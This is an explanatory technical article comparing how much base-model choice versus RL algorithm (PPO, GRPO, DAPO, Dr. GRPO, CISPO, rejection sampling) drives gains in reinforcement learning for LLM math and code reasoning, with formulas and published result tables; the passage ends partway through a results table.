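# Base model family versus RL algorithm in reinforcement learning for reasoning

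## What does it mean to compare a base model with an RL algorithm?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error. The model makes attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of language models use RL widely for mathematics and programming because a computer program can check the answers automatically. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It starts from an existing model, called the base model, and uses an algorithm to turn scores into changes in that model's weights.

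Published results usually give a model's score before and after training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with about seven billion parameters, using an RL algorithm called GRPO. Accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 34.5% to 74.4%. Comparing the base model with the algorithm means asking how much of that final score is due to each.

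The 34.5-point starting score and the 39.9-point gain don't separate the base model's contribution from GRPO's, because the gain was measured only on Qwen2.5-7B. The same algorithm might add 5 points or 50 to another model, and another algorithm might have done just as well on this one. A single run doesn't test either possibility. The starting score is also less reliable than it looks, because base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical replies when the prompt contains no worked examples, as Yue and colleagues note. Part of a gain can therefore come from learning to answer in the expected form.

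### What a base model has already learned

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter stage on a more selective mixture. According to *ReMiT* (2026), this mixture typically has a larger share of science, code and reasoning text, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, falls quickly during the stage. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term "mid-training" to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. The term has no agreed definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as a phase that uses less data than pretraining and more than the training that follows.

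The next stage is instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good replies to example requests (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Developers often add preference tuning, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. RL conventionally comes last.

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful reference case because its developers published the data and intermediate models for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion, and a further stage on long documents, with 50 billion tokens for the 7B model. Three lines of training start from the same 7B base. Think trains the model to write out long reasoning, and Instruct trains it to give short, direct replies. Both use SFT, preference tuning and RLVR. RL-Zero applies RL directly to the base model.

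The "zero" in zero-RL comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-AI trained this model by running GRPO directly on its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without SFT. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI skipped SFT because it hypothesized that human-written reasoning patterns might limit what the model explores. Zero-RL is also useful for comparing base models because there is no instruction tuning between pretraining and RL to affect the results.

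Even so, a base model may already have been trained on instructions and reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and reasoning traces into Olmo 3's mid-training data to prepare the model for later stages. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) showed that Qwen2.5 base models follow instructions well and reflect on their own answers before any RL. Two base models can have been trained on very different amounts of worked mathematics, and outsiders cannot find out how much if a developer keeps its training data private.

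Some papers also apply "base model" to any model RL starts from, including an instruction-tuned one. Yue and colleagues start from purely pretrained models for mathematics but mostly from tuned ones for code, because zero-RL, which trains a purely pretrained model directly, tends to be unstable on code.

### One training step

An RLVR run repeats the same cycle, often thousands of times. The figures below are from DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

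1. The training program draws a batch of problems, 32 per update, and places each in a prompt template that asks for reasoning first and the answer after it.
2. The model writes several complete answers to each problem, 16 in this case. It samples tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ. Each complete answer is a rollout.
3. A verifier grades every rollout. For mathematics it compares the final answer with a reference answer, and for code it runs tests. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever the reasoning looked like. DeepSeek added a separate reward for keeping to the format.
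4. The algorithm converts the rewards into advantages. A rollout's advantage measures how much better it scored than expected.
5. The optimiser adjusts the weights. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so.

The algorithm, in the narrow sense, governs only the last two items. The model generates every rollout the algorithm works on, so if none of the 16 attempts contains a good idea, the algorithm has none to reinforce.

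### How PPO and GRPO compute the advantage

"Better than expected" requires an expectation. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested on simulated robots and Atari games, gets it from a second trained network. This value network, or critic, reads the problem and the answer so far and predicts the reward to come. At each token t the method computes a prediction error:

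δ(t) = reward(t) + γ × V(t+1) − V(t)

Here V is the value network's prediction and γ discounts later rewards. The advantage at token t is the sum of this error and all later ones, with the weight multiplied by γλ at each successive token. If γ and λ both equal 1 and the only reward arrives at the end, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus V(t). Suppose the value network predicts 0.25 at the start of an answer that turns out correct. The first token gets an advantage of +0.75. If the prediction has risen to 0.9 halfway through, the token at that point gets +0.1. PPO can therefore assign different advantages to different parts of the same answer.

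Using a critic means training a second large network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, points out that the critic is typically about as big as the model itself and must learn to make accurate predictions at every token from a reward that arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that long reasoning makes this harder because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on, so a half-finished answer is a poor guide to the outcome.

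Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. It takes the average reward of several rollouts for the same problem as the expectation:

advantage of rollout i = (reward of i − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Apart from rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero. (The variance here is the sum of squared deviations divided by the group size, as in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). Code that divides by the group size minus one gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, including the tokens in the sound first half of an answer that goes wrong at the end.

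| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones therefore get a strong push. The first and last rows matter most for the comparison with base models. When all eight rewards are equal, each reward minus the mean is zero, so every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no gradient. (The standard deviation is also zero, so code usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) *DAPO* (2025), which describes a GRPO variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adds a rule that discards such groups and samples others in their place. In PPO, by contrast, if the critic had predicted 0.1 at some point and all eight answers fail, each answer still gets an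 advantage of about −0.1 at that point.

How often a group is informative depends on the base model. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. For p = 0.25 that is 90%. For p = 0.01 it is below 8%, so more than nine in ten groups are uninformative. With 64 rollouts per problem, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the figure for p = 0.01 rises to 47%.

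### The clipped update

Sampling is slow, so developers often reuse one set of rollouts for several updates. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 portions, with one update for each. After the first update the model is no longer quite the model that wrote the rollouts. PPO and GRPO track the difference with a probability ratio for each token:

ratio = probability of the token under the current model / probability under the model that sampled it

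Both then maximise the same kind of objective, where A is the advantage:

average over tokens of min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. Schulman and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

Clipping removes the gradient for a token whose ratio has already moved far enough in the desired direction, but still allows a move in the wrong direction to be corrected. If a token from one of the correct rollouts in the example (A = +1.73) reaches a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped product is 2.60 and the clipped product is 2.08. The minimum is 2.08 however much further the ratio rises, so raising it brings no further gain. If a token from a wrong rollout (A = −0.58) also reaches a ratio of 1.5, the products are −0.87 and −0.69. The minimum is now the unclipped −0.87, so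 the gradient remains and pushes the token's probability back down.

According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), clipping limits the incentive in the objective, but the ratio itself can still overshoot, for instance because updates on other tokens shift the same weights. Clipping therefore doesn't set a hard limit on how far the model can move.

Two papers that both report using GRPO may also describe noticeably different procedures, partly because the clipping setting ε varies a great deal. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of sampling, so the ratio was 1 at every update and clipping had no effect. For the first RL stage of its later R1 model, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which puts the upper limit at a ratio of 11 and the lower limit below zero, where no ratio can reach. GRPO's original objective also subtracts a penalty for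 drifting away from a reference copy of the model, but many later users, including Yue and colleagues, drop it.

### pass@1 and pass@k

The comparison depends on how the models are scored as much as on how they are trained. The most common score is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Small tests make it noisy. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. *DAPO* ran the whole test 32 times and averaged the results.

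A second measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, again averaged over problems. Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@k. For example, on a test of two problems, one model might solve each problem half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with eight attempts per problem, the first model reaches 99.6% and the second stays at 50%.

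Drawing exactly k answers and checking whether any is right gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed drawing a larger number n, counting the c correct ones, and computing for each problem:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-answer selections that contain only wrong answers. With the same two correct answers out of eight and k = 4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 selections, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them miss both correct answers, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 78.6%. For k = 1 the formula gives 25%, which is the share of the eight answers that are correct.

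The observed success rate of 25% gives a simple estimate of 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68.4%, but Chen and colleagues showed that estimates calculated this way are too low on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that Chen and colleagues' own formula needs independent samples and an n reasonably large relative to k. If n equals k, the estimate for a problem can only be 0 or 1. Yue and colleagues drew between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem.

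Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, affects pass@1 and pass@100 differently. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps only when there are many attempts. Changing the temperature alone can therefore change the result of a comparison between a base model and its trained version.

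### Three ways to set up the comparison

The controlled design that needs the least compute keeps one base model and changes only the algorithm. Yue and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B and six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. They reimplemented all six in the same software and trained on the same 2,000 problems, with 128 prompts per batch and eight rollouts per prompt. Apart from chance, differences in the final scores then come from the algorithms. But researchers must still choose what to hold equal. DAPO replaces uninformative groups, which required three to six times as many samples per batch as the other methods, so an equal number of steps did not mean equal computation. PPO has an extra setting, λ, to which DeepSeek found it highly sensitive, and a poorly tuned PPO would make any rival look good. The result also holds only for the base model tested.

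The reverse design keeps one algorithm and swaps the base model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* covers ten base models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, two Mistral models and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. This design shows whether a recipe works across models, but not why one model gains more than another, because models from different families differ in size, architecture, pretraining data and mid-training all at once.

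The choice of base model can also decide the outcome of a comparison before training begins. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), a study of how learned strategies transfer to new problems, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after rejecting two other models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lacked the basic skills for the task, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after only 20 training steps. The choice was sensible for that study, but a comparison of algorithms on either rejected model might have found no difference because there was no room for one.

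A full cross runs every algorithm on every base model. Only this design can reveal an interaction, meaning that the advantage of one algorithm over another depends on the model. If method A beats method B by 2 points on one base and by 12 on another, a study that uses only one of those bases will find only one of those gaps. Arithmetic alone makes such interactions plausible. Going from 8 to 64 rollouts per problem raises the share of informative groups from 8% to 47% for a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, but only from 90% to nearly 100% for one that succeeds once in four. A full cross is hard to carry out because it needs so many training runs. Six algorithms on ten base models require 60, not counting repeats to measure the effect of chance.

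Models released by different teams do not form such a grid. Among the public RL-trained models listed in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Open-Reasoner-Zero combines PPO with Qwen2.5 base models. DeepScaleR combines GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and its RL training allowed longer answers as it progressed. If one scores higher, the cause could be the algorithm, the starting model or the training recipe, and readers cannot determine which from the scores alone.

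## How much does the choice of RL algorithm change results on one base model?

The most direct evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, who ran six RL algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, using only problems that a program can grade. They tested on 821 held-out problems from the same collection, and on MATH500 to measure transfer to problems from a different source.

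Besides PPO and GRPO, the comparison included RLOO, Reinforce++, ReMax and DAPO. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts for the same problem. In a group of eight with two correct answers, a correct one gets an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. GRPO's values for that group, +1.73 and −0.58, are about twice as large but have the same three-to-one ratio, so the two methods differ mainly in how much weight each group receives. Reinforce++ divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. ReMax generates one extra answer by always choosing the model's most probable token, and uses that answer's reward, 0 or 1, as the expected reward. DAPO changes several parts of GRPO.

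The scores, in percent, came out as follows:

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before RL | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 |
| ReMax | 24.4 | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 |
| GRPO | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| DAPO | 31.4 | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 |
| PPO | 27.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.2 | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 |
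| RLOO | 28.6 | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 |

Yue and colleagues summarise such results with a measure they call the sampling efficiency gap:

gap = pass@256 of the base model − pass@1 of the trained model

The paper measures the gap between the trained model's accuracy with a single answer (pass@1) and the share of problems the base model solves at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Its text reports gaps of 42.6 to 43.9 points on the held-out problems. The base model's pass@256 is 69.1% in all six cases, so this 1.3-point spread comes entirely from differences in pass@1. But the individual pass@1 scores imply a wider spread of 4.3 points, because subtracting each from 69.1 gives gaps from 41.0 (RLOO) to 45.3 (ReMax).

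Even the 4.3-point gap between the strongest and weakest algorithms is small compared with the gains from all six. On the held-out problems, the weakest added 13.6 points and the strongest 17.9. On MATH500, the gains ranged from 39.0 to 41.1 points, so choosing the best algorithm instead of the worst accounted for about a twentieth of the improvement.

Some of the spread may be chance. Yue and colleagues give one score per algorithm, without error bars. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) gives a rough idea of the noise. It compared three nearly identical RLOO runs on an 8B model trained for software tasks, and their average scores differed by about 1.6 points on one set of benchmarks and 2.0 on another. The range widens with more runs, so if three equivalent runs typically span 2 points, six would span about 3, assuming normally distributed noise. By this estimate, chance alone could explain the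 2.1-point spread on MATH500, and the 4.3-point spread on the held-out problems is only somewhat larger than chance would produce.

Training length mattered about as much as the algorithm. The GRPO scores in the table are identical to those Yue and colleagues report after 150 steps. After 450 steps, GRPO's held-out pass@1 had risen from 25.1% to 28.3%, above every algorithm in the table, though the others would presumably have gained from more steps too. The longer run also lowered pass@256 from 68.3% to 63.9%, further below the base model's score.

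Other comparisons on a single base model found small differences between algorithms. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), four variants of GRPO and GSPO raised pass@1 on the AMC 2023 competition from 40.4% to between 59.2% and 61.5%. GSPO is similar to GRPO but computes one probability ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B for 250 steps on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. PPO ended with a reward of 0.567 and GRPO with 0.575.

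### Where DAPO's 20 points came from

Most published alternatives to GRPO change one or two parts of its update. *What Broke & Why* (2026) sorts them by which of five parts they change, and lists three changes for DAPO and two for Dr. GRPO. Yet *DAPO* reports a far larger effect than any in the six-algorithm comparison. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024 and the full DAPO method reached 50%.

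Clip-Higher, one of *DAPO*'s changes, addresses a loss of variety during training. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell quickly in the early GRPO and PPO runs. Some groups eventually consisted of nearly identical answers, which give the algorithm little to compare. *DAPO* traces part of this to the upper clipping limit. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 is above the maximum possible probability, but a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Clip-Higher raises the upper setting to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. Because the difference compounds, ten rounds at the limit raise a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.118 with the new setting, compared with 0.062 with the old one.

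DAPO also changes how the loss weighs long answers. GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers, so a 500-token answer and a 5,000-token answer count equally. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group, which gives the longer answer ten times the weight. This is meant to help the model learn more from good long reasoning and to penalise long stretches of gibberish more heavily.

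Two further changes deal with answers that run past the length limit, which normally earn a penalty even if their reasoning is sound. *DAPO* first excluded cut-off answers from the loss, then added a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480. The remaining change, dynamic sampling, replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

| Method, each row adding to the one above | AIME 2024 |
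|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Exclude cut-off answers from the loss | 36 |
| Clip-Higher | 38 |
| Gradual length penalty | 41 |
| Token-level loss | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

Handling overlong answers differently added 9 of the 20 points, and dynamic sampling added 8. The changes to clipping and averaging, which are closest to what people usually mean by a new RL algorithm, added the other 3. These individual figures are uncertain because *DAPO* reports no repeated training runs, the test has only 30 problems, and adding the changes in a different order could have produced a different gain for each.

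The GRPO baseline in *DAPO* reached 30%, but DeepSeek had reached 47% on the same Qwen2.5-32B base with its R1-Zero procedure, which also uses GRPO. This 17-point gap between two GRPO runs is almost as large as the 20-point gap between plain GRPO and DAPO. *DAPO* suggests that DeepSeek's report left out critical details, and attributes its own low baseline to entropy collapse, noisy rewards and unstable training. The 20 points therefore measure DAPO's gain over a GRPO run with known faults. In the comparison by Yue and colleagues, which used a smaller model and capped answers at 8,192 tokens, DAPO beat GRPO by only 1.4 points on the held-out problems and 1.2 on MATH500.

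### Dr. GRPO and the length of wrong answers

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that GRPO's formula encourages longer wrong answers, whether or not the extra reasoning helps. In many RL runs, answers grow longer as scores improve. Researchers often read this as a sign that the model is learning to reason at greater length, but GRPO's formula could also contribute to the growth.

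The cause is the division by answer length. If two wrong answers from the same group each have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 500 tokens long and the other 2,000, each token in the longer answer receives a quarter of the penalty that each token in the shorter one does. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token than short ones. Among correct answers, short ones are reinforced more strongly per token.

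Dividing by the group's standard deviation introduces another distortion, because it gives extra weight to rare successes and rare failures. A lone correct answer among eight gets 2.65 times the advantage of a correct answer in an evenly split group. Without the division, the ratio would be 1.75.

Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") removes both divisions, leaving the reward minus the group mean, which is RLOO's advantage up to a constant factor. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each version on problems from the MATH dataset and evaluated it on five mathematics tests. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same.

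The Dr. GRPO paper's best-known result, 43.3% on AIME 2024, came from applying the algorithm to Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight GPUs. This shows that the recipe works, but not how much of the score came from the algorithm, because the base model was already specialized for mathematics and scored 16.7% with the same prompt template.

They also found the length division in five public implementations of PPO, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, although PPO's published objective doesn't contain it. Two runs labelled "PPO" and "GRPO" may therefore share a flaw that appears only in GRPO's published objective.

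### A curve for the ceiling and the speed

A single score at the end of a run can't show whether an algorithm is better or merely faster. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to separate the two, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They tracked the pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems during training and fitted this curve to it:

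R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute grows. B and C_mid describe how fast the pass rate rises toward that ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

For ScaleRL, the recipe Khatri and colleagues recommend, the fit gave A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. On this fit, the model reaches half of its eventual gain after 2,542 GPU-hours, 79% after twice as many and 93% after four times as many. The ceilings from three independent runs varied by at most 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. Few studies of RL algorithms report such an error estimate.

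Most of Khatri and colleagues' experiments used an 8B model already trained with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, so they don't test zero-RL. The researchers started with an algorithm close to GRPO, with separate upper and lower clipping limits as in DAPO, and then changed one feature at a time.

Changing the numerical precision had the clearest effect on the ceiling. RL systems often generate answers with one piece of software and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. This error affects the ratio that clipping depends on. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit arithmetic reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. That 9-point gain was twice the spread among the six algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B, although a change in precision is not normally considered a different RL algorithm.

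The form of the loss also changed the ceiling. GRPO and DAPO drop a token from the update once its ratio has passed the limit in the favourable direction. CISPO, a loss from the company MiniMax, uses the ratio as a fixed weight on the token and caps that weight, so every token still contributes. CISPO and GSPO both reached considerably higher ceilings than the DAPO loss. With the DAPO loss, raising the upper clipping limit lifted the ceiling up to a point and then lowered it. CISPO was much less sensitive to its cap, and values of 4, 5 and 8 gave about the same results.

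Other choices mostly affected speed. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the batch's, or not at all gave similar performance, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding on accuracy. Khatri and colleagues also classify loss averaging and the selection of training problems as mainly affecting speed, although some of their individual tests also showed a higher ceiling.

They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. This time all the ceilings were within 0.02 of each other. Even returning to the DAPO loss made no clear difference to the ceiling, though it slowed training: B fell from 2.01 to 1.77 in a fit that held the ceiling fixed. A change that had seemed decisive in a more fragile recipe barely affected ScaleRL's ceiling, probably because several of the changes guard against the same failures.

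Larger differences came from outside the loss function:

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 8B model, longer answers allowed (32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| 8B model, larger batch (2,048 rollouts) | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches raised the performance ceiling, but training approached it more slowly. According to the fitted curves, the standard run reaches 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, while the long-answer run reaches only about 12%. A comparison based on short runs would therefore favor the standard setting, even though its ceiling is lower.

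Replacing the 8B model with Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that activates about 17 billion parameters per token, raised the ceiling by 0.10. Scout passed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The 0.10 gain is at least five times the effect of reversing any one choice in ScaleRL, but almost the same as the 0.09 gain from the precision fix in the weaker recipe. Whether the model matters more than the algorithm therefore depends on how well the algorithm already works. Scout also differs from the 8B model in architecture and training data, so the 0.10 gain doesn't isolate the effect of size.

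### Stability, speed and final level

Much of the disagreement about RL algorithms disappears when stability, speed and final performance are considered separately. An unstable run has no meaningful final score, because the score depends on when the run broke down. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the initial algorithm became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Tuning the upper clipping limit extended that to roughly 5,000, the precision fix to 6,000 and CISPO to 7,000, while the longest ScaleRL run lasted 100,000. The warning sign was the share of answers cut off at the length limit. When it reached 10–15%, training typically deteriorated and did not recover by itself.

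This may explain why DAPO's advantage was large on Qwen2.5-32B but small in the study by Yue and colleagues. *DAPO* trained a bigger model on very long answers, and handling cut-off answers better added 9 points. Yue and colleagues appear to have compared the algorithms after only 150 steps, perhaps before the weaker ones had time to fail. No experiment has tested this explanation by running both algorithms on both models under both sets of conditions.

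Entropy is a less reliable guide to stability than *DAPO* suggests. *DAPO* recommends keeping entropy slowly rising, as it did in that paper's best runs, but entropy fell throughout the ScaleRL runs. Khatri and colleagues also found that runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 rollouts had nearly the same entropy at every step, although the larger batch gave much better results on other tests.

PPO is another algorithm whose ranking changed once its problems were fixed. On long reasoning, its value network has to make hard predictions, and training can collapse. VAPO, a PPO variant from ByteDance, trains the value network before RL begins, adjusts the advantage calculation to the length of the answer and borrows DAPO's changes to the loss. Khatri and colleagues describe it as outperforming both GRPO and DAPO. Since VAPO includes much of DAPO, its lead suggests that a well-trained value network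 can be worth the extra compute. The near tie between PPO and GRPO on short tasks doesn't rule this out.

Differences in speed can look like differences in quality if training stops early. *TIER* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to use software tools with plain GRPO, batch-normalised GRPO and DAPO, keeping the reward, rollout budget and settings the same. DAPO reached a training reward of about 0.9 by step 100. Batch-normalised GRPO approached its maximum by step 200, and plain GRPO plateaued before jumping later. By step 500 all three had high rewards. *DAPO* reports that dynamic sampling reached the same performance in fewer steps in one test, so some of the 8 points it credits to that change may reflect speed.

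The 2026 comparisons use nearly equal conditions, but they do not tune the algorithms equally. Shared settings, as in *TIER*, can suit one algorithm better than another. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), for example, GRPO averaged 56.4% with an upper clipping limit of 0.28 and 56.6% at 0.32, but deteriorated sharply at 0.4. DeepSeek used a limit of 10 for R1, so the safe range must depend on the rest of the training setup. Copying one setting from another team's recipe could therefore make GRPO look much worse than it is.

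Some studies tune the algorithms unequally on purpose. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) tried nine configurations of rejection sampling on each training set and kept the best, but ran GRPO with a single recipe, so that poor tuning of rejection sampling couldn't explain a win for GRPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) made a more even comparison for preference tuning. It evaluated 20 variants of DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies, and none improved on the original. It also found that algorithm rankings reversed between 3B and 7B models, so algorithms that tie at one size may not tie at another.

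The strongest counterexample comes from tasks where a model acts over many turns. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) trained models on a crafting game, a simulated grid world and web research. A 3B model trained with GRPO scored higher than a 7B model trained with REINFORCE++, and the paper concludes that the algorithm mattered more than model size. It argues that rewards from long episodes are too noisy for REINFORCE++, whereas GRPO reduces the noise by comparing attempts. That is plausible, since success in a long task can depend on many lucky steps. But Yue and colleagues found the opposite order on mathematics, with REINFORCE++ 2.9 points ahead of GRPO on the held-out problems. The reversal could come from episode length or from the settings each team chose, and telling which would require a test that tunes both algorithms on both kinds of task.

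## Can rejection sampling match reinforcement learning?

PPO, GRPO and the variants compared so far learn from wrong answers as well as correct ones. Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers, so comparing it with those algorithms shows how much they gain from the extra machinery. One round has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem.
2. A verifier grades the answers, and the training program keeps only the correct ones.
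3. The model trains on the kept answers as if a person had written them, which makes them more probable.

The next round usually samples from the updated model. Papers also call the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), RAFT or, when it runs for several rounds, expert iteration.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a 6B model with rejection sampling. The model stopped improving once it solved no new problems, because failed problems gave no training signal. It improved further when it was shown the correct answer and asked to write reasoning that led there. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared expert iteration with PPO on fine-tuned Llama 2 models. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, expert iteration reached 48% at 7B and 53% at 13B, while the best PPO runs reached 46% and 51%. The paper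 attributed the similar results to limited exploration, since both methods mostly drew on solutions the models could already produce.

### The link to policy gradients

PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which means they adjust the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. For one problem, the expected reward is

J = sum over all answers a of π(a) × r(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the model writes answer a, and r(a) is the reward. The gradient of π(a) equals π(a) times the gradient of log π(a), so

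gradient of J = average over sampled answers of r(a) × gradient of log π(a)

If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, wrong answers contribute nothing to the policy gradient, so the update only raises the log-probability of the correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers has the same gradient, apart from a constant factor. Zelikman and colleagues used this derivation to describe STaR as an approximate policy gradient. The match is exact only for a single update on fresh samples, and becomes approximate when training reuses the answers for several updates or removes duplicates.

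For the earlier group of eight rollouts with two correct, the methods weight each answer's gradient as follows:

| | Each of the 2 correct answers | Each of the 6 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | +1 | 0 |
| Reward minus group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Rewards of +1 and −1, no baseline | +1 | −1 |

GRPO also pushes the model away from the six wrong answers, with a combined weight (−3.46) equal in size to that of the two correct ones (+3.46). With unlimited fresh samples, this push would add no information about the problem, because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1 and raising the total for correct answers lowers the total for wrong ones. In practice, each update uses only a few answers per problem, and it matters which ones it pushes on.

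### RAFT against GRPO and PPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested rejection sampling on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised for mathematics, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The training data came from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. Each iteration used 1,024 problems and four answers per problem, with rewards of +1 and −1.

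RAFT follows the three steps above in every iteration. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. Reinforce is a plain policy gradient with no baseline, and Reinforce-Rej removes the groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Iterative DPO repeats DPO, each time on new answers from the current model. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 answers per problem.

| | Qwen: MATH500 | Qwen: Minerva Math | Qwen: Olympiad Bench | Qwen: average | Llama: MATH500 | Llama: Minerva Math | Llama: Olympiad Bench | Llama: average |
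|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 26.3 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 13.1 |
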